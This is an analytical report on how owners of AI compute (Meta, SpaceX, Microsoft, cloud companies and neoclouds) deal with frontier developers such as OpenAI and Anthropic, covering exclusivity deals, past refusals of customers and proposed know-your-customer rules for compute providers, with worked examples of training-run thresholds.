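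Between those two reports, on July 29, Meta announced free cash flow of only $784 million for the quarter, compared with an average of about $12 billion over the previous eight, giving investors more cause for complaint. Its shares fell as much as 10% after hours before recovering slightly. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta was getting many offers for its compute, at prices well above what it had paid, and that it planned to enter the cloud business. But he said it would be "foolish to basically just sell all of the compute" for a short-term profit, because Meta could earn a higher margin by selling AI services that ran on it.

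If the $10 billion lease had lasted two years, Anthropic would have paid Meta $1.25 billion a quarter. That is more than Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter but less than its shortfall in the third. The shortfall looks larger in the fourth. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September and forecast $135–145 billion for the year, which left $49–59 billion for the last three months. If its operations brought in no more cash than in the third quarter, it would be short by $16–26 billion, and Anthropic's rent would have covered less than a tenth of that.

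Meta also had $82 billion in cash and securities, enough for at least three quarters like that one. It could afford to turn Anthropic down even though its investors wanted rental income.

Nobody has reported why it did. Meta launched its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in the third quarter, so it had a reason not to help a competitor. It may also have needed the chips. In November its president, Dina Powell McCormick, said finding enough computing power took up nearly 80% of her time. By December, Meta was close to renting about 375 megawatts from Crux AI, a company backed by Google and the investment firm Blackstone, and was negotiating a separate lease with Google's cloud business. Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026) reports that each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars, though neither company had signed.

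Meta's shares rose on the prospect that it would rent out computing capacity. Five months later, it was still only exploring a cloud business and was trying to rent much more capacity from others. A shortage of chips is therefore the likelier explanation for its refusal, though Meta could also have been unwilling to help Anthropic.

### SpaceX before and after its share sale

SpaceX had much less money to fall back on. It spent $12.7 billion on its AI division in 2025, three times what it spent on its rocket business, and analysts expected it to spend more than $37 billion in 2026. The rents it had agreed with Anthropic and Google by early June would bring in about $26 billion over a full year, or 70% of that expected spending.

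The investors who mattered most to SpaceX that spring were those who might buy its shares when it went public in June. The company signed both tenants shortly before the offering, so it could show prospective buyers contracts instead of forecasts of Grok's popularity. SpaceX had no public share price to protect yet, but a poor reception would have reduced how much it could raise.

Investor pressure probably contributed to Musk's later decision to sideline some of SpaceX's own AI projects, but Grok had few users, which would have been a good reason to rent out the chips even if he had owned the whole company. Prospective shareholders also had no say in which tenants he chose.

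Short leases like the ones SpaceX signed can satisfy investors without the owner giving up much control. ARPU's *Megawatts for Rent* reports that Zuckerberg told Bloomberg he found "the SpaceX model" of short deals at a large premium interesting. He denied that Meta had overbuilt, but said offers were so high that renting out capacity might sometimes be worth more than Meta's own use of it. Investors looking at the next few quarters may like a short lease as much as a long one, because the cash arrives just as soon.

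### What a share price can prove

To measure how news affects a company's share price, economists estimate how the shares would have moved that day without the news, given the rest of the market. They attribute the difference between that estimate and the actual movement to the news. This works only if investors learned one important thing about the company that day. Owners usually discuss their capacity when they publish their quarterly results, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

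The table lists the main price movements of 2026 alongside the other news. Microsoft's July figures come from SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) and the transcript of the call. Its late October figures come mostly from Martin and The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*.

| Date | Owner | News about capacity | Share price | Other news |
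|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 28–29 | Microsoft | Own products come before Azure | −10% | Weak PC forecast, high spending, reliance on OpenAI |
| July 1 | Meta | May rent out spare capacity | +8.8% | No quarterly results |
| July 29 | Meta | Plans a cloud business but won't sell all its compute | −10%, then −7% after hours | Free cash flow down to $784 million, net income down 14% |
| July 29 | Microsoft | Azure up 43% | +9% | Strong results, $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic shares |
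| October 21–22 | Meta | No rental business yet | −6% to −7% | Negative free cash flow, $9.9 billion legal charge, new class of shares |
| October 28 | Alphabet | Cloud revenue doubled | more than −10% after hours | Free cash flow of −$9.1 billion, slower search advertising |
| October 28 | Microsoft | Azure up 48% | +3% to +5% after hours | Spending below forecast, free cash flow of $18.6 billion |

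The rise in Meta's share price on July 1 is the best evidence that investors like rental income, because it did not coincide with quarterly results. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds that would have to compete with Meta, fell 13.9% and 17% the same day. Investors evidently took the report seriously and expected Meta to add to the supply of computing capacity for rent.

Investors may also have liked the report because they thought Meta might spend less, and they may have cared little whether it rented anything out. An index of chip companies fell 11% over two days, which suggests that some investors expected Meta to buy fewer chips. Most analysts doubted that Meta would cut its spending, according to the Journal's July article.

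Share price moves at Alphabet and Microsoft suggest that investors care more about whether a company can pay for its spending than about how it divides its chips between customers and its own use. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, almost as much as Azure's, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Its shares still fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading because the rest of the company disappointed. Microsoft's shares rose the same evening; its cloud business grew more slowly, but it had positive free cash flow.

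None of these movements shows that investors object when an owner turns away a particular developer. Evidence of that would have to come from a day when an owner refused a large tenant, announced nothing else and had another tenant ready at the same rent, because investors who only wanted the income would then have no reason to sell.

### Founders who can't be outvoted

Unhappy shareholders can sell, complain or vote. Voting achieves little at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. According to Sözcü's *Meta'nın kârı beklentinin yüzde 50 altında kaldı*, Meta said in an October filing that a proposed California tax on billionaires could force him to sell shares, which could cut his voting power to about 53% or less.

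Meta's answer was a new class of non-voting shares. Shareholders would get one for each share they held, so Zuckerberg could sell his new shares and keep his votes. The company can also sell non-voting shares to pay for data centres. Suppose a founder has 60 of a company's 100 votes. If the company sells 20 new shares with one vote each, the founder then has 60 of 120 votes, or 50%. If the new shares carry no votes, the founder keeps 60%. Meta can therefore raise money from investors without giving them more influence over how it uses its chips.

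Buyers can still demand a lower price for shares without votes, and lenders can demand more interest or refuse to lend. A founder who needs hundreds of billions of dollars has to persuade them even if nobody can remove him. He also loses money when the shares fall. Voting control gives Zuckerberg more time to prove his critics wrong, but only as long as Meta can raise the money.

Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX, yet he started renting out computing capacity sooner than Zuckerberg did. Money probably explains the difference. Meta's advertising business brought in more cash each quarter than SpaceX's AI division was expected to spend in nine months, so Zuckerberg could act on his belief that his own AI would be worth more than rent. Microsoft has no controlling founder, but its managers still defended their priorities in January, when its shares were already falling. A profitable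 company can evidently resist its investors for some time even without a controlling founder.

Google's founders also hold shares with extra votes. According to the Journal's October account, one of them, Sergey Brin, has at times overridden the formal process for allocating computing power and moved it to projects he considered important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little computing power went to long-term research.

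Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing capacity in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. The Journal does not say that Google took the chips to rent them out, but the episode shows that an owner risks losing researchers to a competitor if it rents out capacity they want.

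It also shows that an owner does not always allocate its chips by price. A developer that wants more of Google's capacity may be competing with a project that Brin favours, and offering a higher rent might not be enough. A contract makes the developer's position much safer. Brin can move chips between Google's own teams at will, but taking them from Anthropic could breach Google's contract.

### What lenders to neoclouds want

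A neocloud has no advertising business to pay for its chips, so it borrows, and its lenders have a strong interest in who rents the chips. Suppose a neocloud borrows $800 million at 10% interest and repays it in equal instalments over five years. It owes about $211 million a year, and running the chips costs another $50 million a year. One possible tenant offers $300 million a year for five years. Another offers $360 million but will commit to only one year.

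With the first tenant, the neocloud has $39 million left each year after repaying its lender. With the second, it has $99 million left in the first year. But if rents then fall by half, to $180 million, it will be $81 million short in each of the next four years. Its first-year surplus will cover only a little more than one year's shortfall.

If rents rise instead, the neocloud's shareholders keep the extra profit, and the lender still gets only its $211 million a year. The lender therefore gains little from a tenant that pays more for a shorter time, and it could lose a lot if the chips later go unrented.

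A five-year contract protects the lender only if the tenant can still pay in the fifth year. A startup with enough money for two years can sign the same contract as Microsoft, but its promise to pay is worth much less, so neoclouds ask startups for the large deposits and guarantors described earlier. The biggest developers also have guarantors, such as Google and Broadcom for Anthropic, but they find them more easily because a chip designer or cloud company can profit from the developer's growth.

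Crux AI, a new supplier, is discussing a lease that would give one tenant, Meta, three-quarters of its first 500 megawatts. It plans to have that capacity running in 2027. Blackstone committed $5 billion of capital to the company in May 2026, and by December Crux had asked banks to raise a planned loan from $22 billion to $29 billion. If the loan and Blackstone's capital were its only funds, 85% of its money would be borrowed.

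Trading Center's *Meta tratta 375 megawatt con Crux AI* points out that a tenant of that size makes demand more predictable but also leaves the supplier exposed if the tenant cuts back. Lenders would probably rather take that risk with Meta than with several young companies that might all run short of money in the same downturn. The other 125 megawatts may not be available either, since Crux AI could have promised them to someone else.

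Lenders have reasons to become stricter. *Google晶片版圖再下一城！Meta傳接近敲定數百億美元租約 包下TPU大單*, published in December by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, described doubts about how neoclouds would manage their debts, how well their chips would hold their value and whether Nvidia would keep supporting them financially. If lenders expect old chips to be worth less, they will want the first tenant's contract to repay more of the loan.

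Once a large developer has signed, the same lenders help to protect it. A neocloud that ended the contract would lose the rent that repays its loan, so it would first need to find an equally reliable tenant. A new developer has no such protection and may struggle to rent capacity at all. CoreWeave had sold almost all its capacity by December and had orders stretching into 2027, so it would have few chips to offer a newcomer.

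## What past exclusivity deals and refusals did to developers

If compute owners have power over developers, we would expect some to have used it already. Microsoft has the longest record. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until early 2025 and sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's. Anthropic's early deals with Amazon and Google are a useful comparison. Amazon and Microsoft have also each cut off a customer outside frontier AI while under public pressure.

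### How OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft

OpenAI started on Amazon's cloud. Amazon gave it $50 million of computing in return for $10 million in committed funds, according to a 2016 Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found in court filings. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, used the contract's September 2016 renewal date to negotiate what he called a $50 million compute donation from Microsoft over three years.

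Microsoft's managers were not sure OpenAI was worth the trouble, but they worried about losing it to Amazon. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* describes emails in which chief technology officer Kevin Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips it could get elsewhere.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), OpenAI's published code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later, in December 2020. By then Microsoft had built, for OpenAI's sole use, a supercomputer that Microsoft said was among the five largest publicly disclosed in the world. The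 two companies renewed the exclusivity in January 2023.

Microsoft could probably have done OpenAI the most harm in these years, because OpenAI had agreed to use no other cloud and would have needed many months to move back. But Microsoft had little reason to do so, since it had a stake in OpenAI's profits and relied on OpenAI's models for its own products. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more worried about depending on OpenAI. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* describes an April 2022 email in which he feared that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen the young Microsoft to supply software for its personal computers, and Microsoft outgrew it.

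By November 2023 Nadella sounded more confident, saying that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to continue the work alone. The legal rights came from its licence to OpenAI's technology. Without that licence, Microsoft could have cut off OpenAI's computing but could not have replaced OpenAI's models.

### When one supplier was too slow

In October 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would do more to find its own data centres and chips. She had already told shareholders that Microsoft was moving too slowly, Data Center Dynamics reported. Altman was concerned that OpenAI would fall behind Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder. xAI had just built Colossus 1, a large cluster in Memphis that it would rent to Anthropic two years later.

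OpenAI had already found a way around the exclusivity. In June 2024 it agreed to rent hundreds of megawatts of capacity in a data centre that Oracle was building in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft was formally a party to the contract, but OpenAI negotiated it directly with Oracle, according to Bisnow. Microsoft rented the servers from Oracle and passed them on to OpenAI, which ran Azure's software on them. Microsoft still counted the business as Azure revenue.

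Oracle had planned to supply computing capacity to xAI. When xAI withdrew from the project that summer, Oracle quickly rented the capacity to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Siegler, who writes a technology newsletter. In this case, at least, an owner easily replaced one frontier developer with another.

Nobody has published an estimate of how long Microsoft's slowness delayed OpenAI. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it drew, still roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, though it might have grown faster if OpenAI had been free to choose its suppliers. With capacity tripling each year, a three-month delay would have left OpenAI with about 24% less capacity on any given day.

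The complaints do not show that Microsoft was deliberately rationing OpenAI. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, so OpenAI may simply have been waiting its turn. OpenAI also had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted looser terms from Microsoft.

### From exclusivity to a right of first refusal

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusivity over OpenAI's new capacity would become a right of first refusal, meaning OpenAI had to offer Microsoft any new business before taking it elsewhere. Microsoft also said it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build capacity, mainly for research and training, which implies that OpenAI had needed its permission. The same day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. GeekWire reported that the new terms allowed OpenAI to work on it with Oracle and others.

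Replacing full exclusivity with a right of first refusal greatly reduced Microsoft's ability to hold OpenAI back. Microsoft had been able to decline to build a data centre and also refuse to let OpenAI rent one from someone else. After the change, it had to supply the capacity itself or let another owner do so.

Such a right can still discourage other suppliers. Suppose Oracle spends three months planning a campus for OpenAI and offers a price. If Microsoft matches the offer, Oracle's planning is wasted. Oracle wins only when Microsoft, which knows OpenAI's needs well, thinks the contract isn't worth having. A cautious supplier might therefore ask for a higher price or decide not to bid. Stargate went ahead, so the right evidently did not deter every large supplier.

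Microsoft gave up the right nine months later, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The two companies had been negotiating for almost a year, often with difficulty, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also kept about 27% of OpenAI.

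By then Microsoft had little use for its right to match offers, since it would have declined to match most of them. OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity every year. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) pointed out that this was far more than Microsoft would have wanted to finance. In exchange for the right, Microsoft got a large firm order for Azure, equal to about 18% of the $1.4 trillion if that total included the order.

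### The limits on OpenAI's sales

Microsoft kept its control over OpenAI's sales for longer. After January 2025 OpenAI could rent chips from other owners, but Azure remained the only large cloud through which outside programmers could use its models. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, wrote in a memo leaked in April 2026 that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Many companies already kept their data and software on Amazon's cloud and wanted to use OpenAI's models there.

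OpenAI forced Microsoft to reconsider its exclusivity by making a $50 billion deal with Amazon in February 2026. Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action the next month (Windows Central, *OpenAI ended Microsoft’s exclusivity today*). Altman and Nadella personally negotiated new terms (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*). On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

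Microsoft kept several benefits in return. OpenAI still releases its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, although OpenAI may now license it to others. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

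Microsoft has also earned more from OpenAI since the exclusivity ended. It received $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The average over the previous four quarters was about $6 billion. Microsoft does not say how much of this is rent and how much is its share of OpenAI's revenue, so the rise does not prove that OpenAI is using more of Microsoft's chips.

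Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing capacity ended once OpenAI wanted more than Microsoft was willing to build. Its exclusivity over sales lasted longer. Microsoft was making money from that arrangement and could enforce it without building anything. Exclusivity therefore seems to have affected who profited from OpenAI more than what OpenAI could build. Microsoft never tried to stop OpenAI while OpenAI had no other supplier to turn to, so the history does not show what would have happened if it had tried.

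### Three partnerships compared

The FTC's staff compared Microsoft's deal with OpenAI to Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. In January 2024 the commission ordered all five companies to hand over their agreements, their internal analyses of the deals and documents showing how much influence the partners had over each other. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it do this without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the staff published their findings in January 2025.

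To protect commercial secrets, the staff often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without naming the partnership, so readers usually can't tell whether the term bound OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

At least one deal allowed the cloud company's executives to advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies used such rights to different degrees, and that some could affect a developer's daily work much more than others.

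OpenAI's exclusive contract was already public. The staff found that at least one developer also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model first, or offer a much better version, through its own service. A term like this affects how a developer sells its models but does not prevent it from training them.

By the time of the study, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, while the press reported OpenAI's commitment only as "billions". The staff called this circular spending, because much of the investment returns to the investor as cloud revenue. If a cloud company invests $4 billion, gets it all back in cloud orders and spends $2.5 billion filling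 them, it has in effect paid $2.5 billion for its shares in the developer.

A commitment like this ties up money that the developer might have spent with another supplier, but a fast-growing developer soon needs much more than the minimum. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to Amazon averaged $800 million a year over five years. Its current commitment averages about $11 billion a year, and it also has large contracts with several other owners.

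One cloud company wrote in an internal document that building for its developer partner carried little risk, because the company could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. SpaceX's lawyers later made the same claim about Anthropic's chips, but they were trying to persuade a regulator. The cloud company's document is better evidence that large owners think they can replace a tenant, because the company wrote it for its own managers.

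Partnerships have given cloud companies information about developers. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner had and how its revenue was changing each week. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive. An owner with this kind of information can judge how much rent a developer could afford and how badly losing its chips would hurt it. The owner can also learn enough about building models to need the developer less.

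The study describes what the owners were entitled to do, but the staff said that measuring the effect on competition was beyond its scope. Two of the commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible future effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". This is a fair criticism of the staff's predictions, but it does not apply to the contract terms or the companies' own documents.

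### Customers that cloud companies cut off

On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that it would suspend Parler's account the following night. Amazon said Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and asked a federal court in Seattle to make Amazon restore the service while the lawsuit proceeded.

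Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore Parler's service temporarily. She found that the contract also let Amazon suspend or end the service immediately if Parler or its users broke the content rules, and that Parler had not denied breaking them. She saw very little evidence for Parler's claim that Amazon had conspired with Twitter. The ruling decided only the request for temporary service, but Parler dropped the federal case before trial.

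Parler came back online on February 15 after five weeks, hosted by a small company called SkySilk. Larger hosts had turned it down, and Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores. Publicity can lead every owner to refuse the same customer at the same time without any agreement between them, because each fears the criticism that the last one received.

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit was slower and narrower. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 6 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft employees protested, and the company opened another review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft's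 terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of the defence ministry was using. It continued to supply Israel with cybersecurity services.

The decision may have had little practical effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its recordings within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes, which would take about a week to transfer at 100 gigabits per second. A unit that needed only storage could change cloud providers much faster than a frontier developer that needed hundreds of megawatts of working chips.

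No cloud company is publicly known to have refused a frontier developer because it thought the developer's AI was unsafe. Musk said he could reclaim Anthropic's chips if its AI harmed humanity, but there is no report that he has tried. Nobody has reported why Meta turned Anthropic down. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026 was a government's decision, not a cloud company's.

Amazon and Microsoft faced an easier choice than an owner of computing capacity would face with a reckless AI developer, because the public could read about the conduct in both cases and existing rules clearly forbade it. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. An owner that respected its customers' privacy in the same way would struggle to discover that one of them was training a dangerous model, unless an employee or a journalist revealed it.

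The owners also had much less money at stake then than they do with large AI developers now. Parler was a small customer of a cloud business with $45 billion of revenue in 2020. OpenAI brings in over a tenth of Microsoft's revenue, and Anthropic brings in more than a third of SpaceX's.

### The record in one table

If a developer found other capacity before its contract changed, the delay in the table is a minimum. The last column describes what the customer had achieved by late 2026, except for Parler, where it describes the first months after the suspension.

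| Owner and customer | What the owner did | What the customer did next | Delay | Did it still build what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to January 2025 | Exclusive supply | Rented from Oracle through Microsoft | Unknown, but OpenAI complained of slow supply in 2024 | Yes |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, January to October 2025 | Right of first refusal | Announced Stargate with Oracle and others | None reported | Yes |
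| Microsoft and OpenAI, until April 2026 | Limits on sales through other clouds | Made a deal with Amazon, then renegotiated | At least two months | Yes |
| Amazon and Google with Anthropic, from 2023 | Investment linked to cloud spending | Added other suppliers | None reported | Yes, though short of capacity in 2026 |
| Meta and Anthropic, 2026 | Declined to rent | Enlarged its SpaceX contract and bought short-term compute | Unknown | It kept growing, at a higher cost |
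| A large cloud company and AI startups, 2023 | Had no capacity for short contracts | Unknown | Often several months | Unknown |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Suspended all services | Moved to a smaller host | Five weeks | It returned, but without its place in the main app stores |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Disabled some services | Had reportedly already moved its data | Apparently none | Unknown |

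OpenAI and Anthropic did well despite the owners' exclusivity deals and refusals. Both could raise billions of dollars, and several owners wanted their business. A developer without those advantages might have done much worse under the same contracts.

### Developers that never got capacity

The startups in the table come from a 2023 document by one of the three cloud companies, which the FTC's staff quoted without naming the company. The company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed a lot of chips for a short time to train their models but could not commit to long contracts. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the scarce chips. Late that year, developers were waiting months to rent AI chips from the big clouds. One told reporters that it was "literally not possible"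 to get them without an existing contract or payment in advance.

The cloud company had promised much of its capacity to larger customers, which could hurt these startups even if the company didn't want them to fail. Nobody knows how many of them gave up.

The record of past refusals looks more encouraging than it should if it covers only startups that went on to train large models. Suppose 40 startups ask for chips, and owners supply ten and refuse 30. Six of the 30 find other chips and train the models they had planned. The other 24 close or build products on somebody else's model. A researcher who later studies every startup that trained a large model will find 16, including the six that were refused. Because all six succeeded, refusal will appear to do no lasting harm, even though only a fifth of the refused startups built what they wanted.

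It is also possible to overestimate the harm from refusals. Owners turn away startups that look unlikely to pay, and many of those would have failed even with plenty of chips. If all 24 had poor ideas, the refusals did little harm. A founder whose company has failed may also find it easier to blame a shortage of chips than a lack of customers.

A better test would use the owners' lists of applicants. A researcher could compare startups that barely got capacity with those that barely missed it, since the two groups should have had similar prospects. If the second group was much less likely to release a model in the next two years, the refusals were probably the cause. Cloud companies do not publish these lists. The FTC can legally demand them, but its 2024 orders focused on the three partnerships.

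## How customer-vetting rules would work and whom they would empower

Compute owners already check who their customers are, mainly to make sure they can pay. Several proposals would require owners to ask more questions, report some customers to the government and turn others away. Such rules could stop a reckless developer from moving to a less careful owner. They could also give owners new information about their rivals and a lawful reason to refuse to serve them.

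### What owners check now

Heim and colleagues found that owners routinely collect a customer's name, address, bank details and tax number, and the IP addresses its staff log in from. An order for thousands of chips also goes through a sales team, which has good reason to investigate a customer that will owe tens of millions of dollars.

An acceptable-use policy sets out what customers may do with the capacity. Amazon's forbids, among other things, fraud, incitement to violence, child sexual exploitation, attacks on other computers and spam. Such policies mostly cover harm that somebody can notice and report. They don't usually limit the size of the model a customer trains or require tests for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues suggest that owners could add their own safety conditions. Elon Musk's personal vetting of Anthropic was an informal version of this.

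Each owner writes its own policy and decides when to enforce it, so a customer that one owner rejects can try another with looser terms.

### The scheme step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes customer-vetting rules modeled on those for banks. American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns them, watch for unusual activity and report it to the Treasury. Under the proposal, compute owners would have similar duties, but only for customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model.

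The threshold is a total number of operations, because a developer can train the same model on many chips for a short time or on fewer chips for longer. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Officials would review the threshold regularly with the industry, and might lower it if better methods produced the same abilities with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

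A customer that expects to pass the threshold has to prove its identity and name its directors, board members, and anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The test of control is as important as the test of ownership, because a company with five equal shareholders has nobody above 25%. The compute owner checks the answers against government registers and asks what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help to expose shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the register, so compute owners would have to do more to identify shell companies themselves.

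The compute owner then tracks how much compute the customer uses, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reaches the threshold before completing the checks, the owner cuts off its access. The owner also records every customer it accepts or refuses above the threshold. Researchers studying how refusals affect developers lack this kind of record, although the scheme would produce it only for the largest customers.

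Certain warning signs about a customer would trigger a report to the government. These include being on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source, directors with ties to a country of concern, and activity that doesn't match the stated purpose. Another is a request for much more compute than today's leading models need, which almost any developer trying to overtake the leaders would make.

As a last step, the government could order an owner to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. It could also fine owners that ignored their duties and reward employees who reported them. Banking shows why penalties matter. American regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

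A fine of that size would not deter a compute owner. In the glut described earlier, an owner that refused to rent 100,000 chips to a developer gave up $183 million a month. If officials caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1.83 billion for each month of illegal supply to make obeying more profitable. In the shortage, where refusing cost $18 million a month, a fine of about $180 million per month of supply would be enough. Vetting rules are therefore easiest to enforce when owners have other tenants waiting.

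### What the owner can verify

Heim and colleagues would have compute owners protect models from theft, keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce the rules. Record keeping mostly means storing what owners already collect. Verification takes more effort because the owner has to compare a customer's claims with what its machines are doing.

Heim and colleagues think owners can probably verify customers' identities, since few customers rent on this scale and owners can investigate each one closely. Owners can also estimate how many operations a customer has used (compute accounting). For the largest jobs, they can probably distinguish training from inference and other work (workload classification). But they can't currently check which data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking at the developer's code and data.

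Enforcement has a similar limit. An owner can easily shut down a customer's whole account, but it can't block only a dangerous model unless it can tell the customer's models apart.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

The US government used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold in 2023. Suppose a developer trains a model of that size on chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their peak on average. The run then takes

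10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about 29 days on 100,000 chips. At the average of $5.30 per chip-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June 2026, it would cost roughly $370 million.

The owner's bill shows the number of chip-hours, but not that the chips ran at 40% of full speed. At full speed, they would have done 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A cautious owner might assume full speed and decide that the customer had reached the threshold after less than 12 days. An owner that assumed 40% would send its two warnings after about 14 and 23 days.

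The bill also doesn't show what the operations were for. The same chips could have trained ten models of 10²⁵ operations each, or answered users' questions for a month. Egan and Heim add that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the final training run, because developers run experiments first. A developer whose final run takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations could reach 10²⁶ by the owner's count.

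The table shows what else the owner could learn about the run.

| Information | Can the owner see it? | What it reveals about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes, but a customer can falsify much of this | Who ordered the chips, if the owner checks carefully |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, and a customer can hardly alter it | 69 million chip-hours |
| Power use and traffic between chips | Yes, but a customer can disguise it if it accepts slower work | Probably training, not inference |
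| How busy each chip is | Some owners collect this | The 40% utilisation, and so a better estimate of the total |
| Code, training data and the model itself | No, unless the customer allows it | What the model can do and whether it is dangerous |

Power use and traffic help identify training because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and constantly exchange results, but send little to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software used measurements from the machines to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers in those experiments ran most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify.

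Even software that classifies jobs correctly 95% of the time may not be accurate enough. Suppose an owner has 1,000 large jobs, and ten of them are training runs above the threshold. The software will find nine or ten of those, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 990, so about five out of six flagged jobs will be false alarms. Heim and colleagues propose that owners ask customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declaration with the measurements, and investigate when the two don't match.

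### Work spread over several owners

If the developer in the example split its run equally among three owners, each would supply about 23 million chip-hours and count a third of 10²⁶ operations, too few to reach even the 50% warning. Bank customers have used the same method, known as structuring, splitting cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Running a single training job at three distant sites at once would be slow. The developer could instead train for ten days at one site, save the partly trained model and continue at the next. Transferring a 15-terabyte model file at 100 gigabits per second would take 20 minutes. Finding three owners who would each rent out 100,000 chips for ten days would be harder. Egan and Heim expect most frontier developers to prefer one large cluster, which makes them easier to spot.

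A developer's total compute can be hard to measure even when the developer isn't hiding anything. Anthropic rents from at least six owners for ordinary commercial reasons, and none of them can calculate Anthropic's total compute from the bills they send it.

Owners could compare their customer lists, though American antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Alternatively, every owner could report its large customers to a regulator, which would add up the totals. Reporting to a regulator is safer for developers, because owners that know who rents from whom could more easily agree among themselves to refuse somebody.

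### The law up to December 2026

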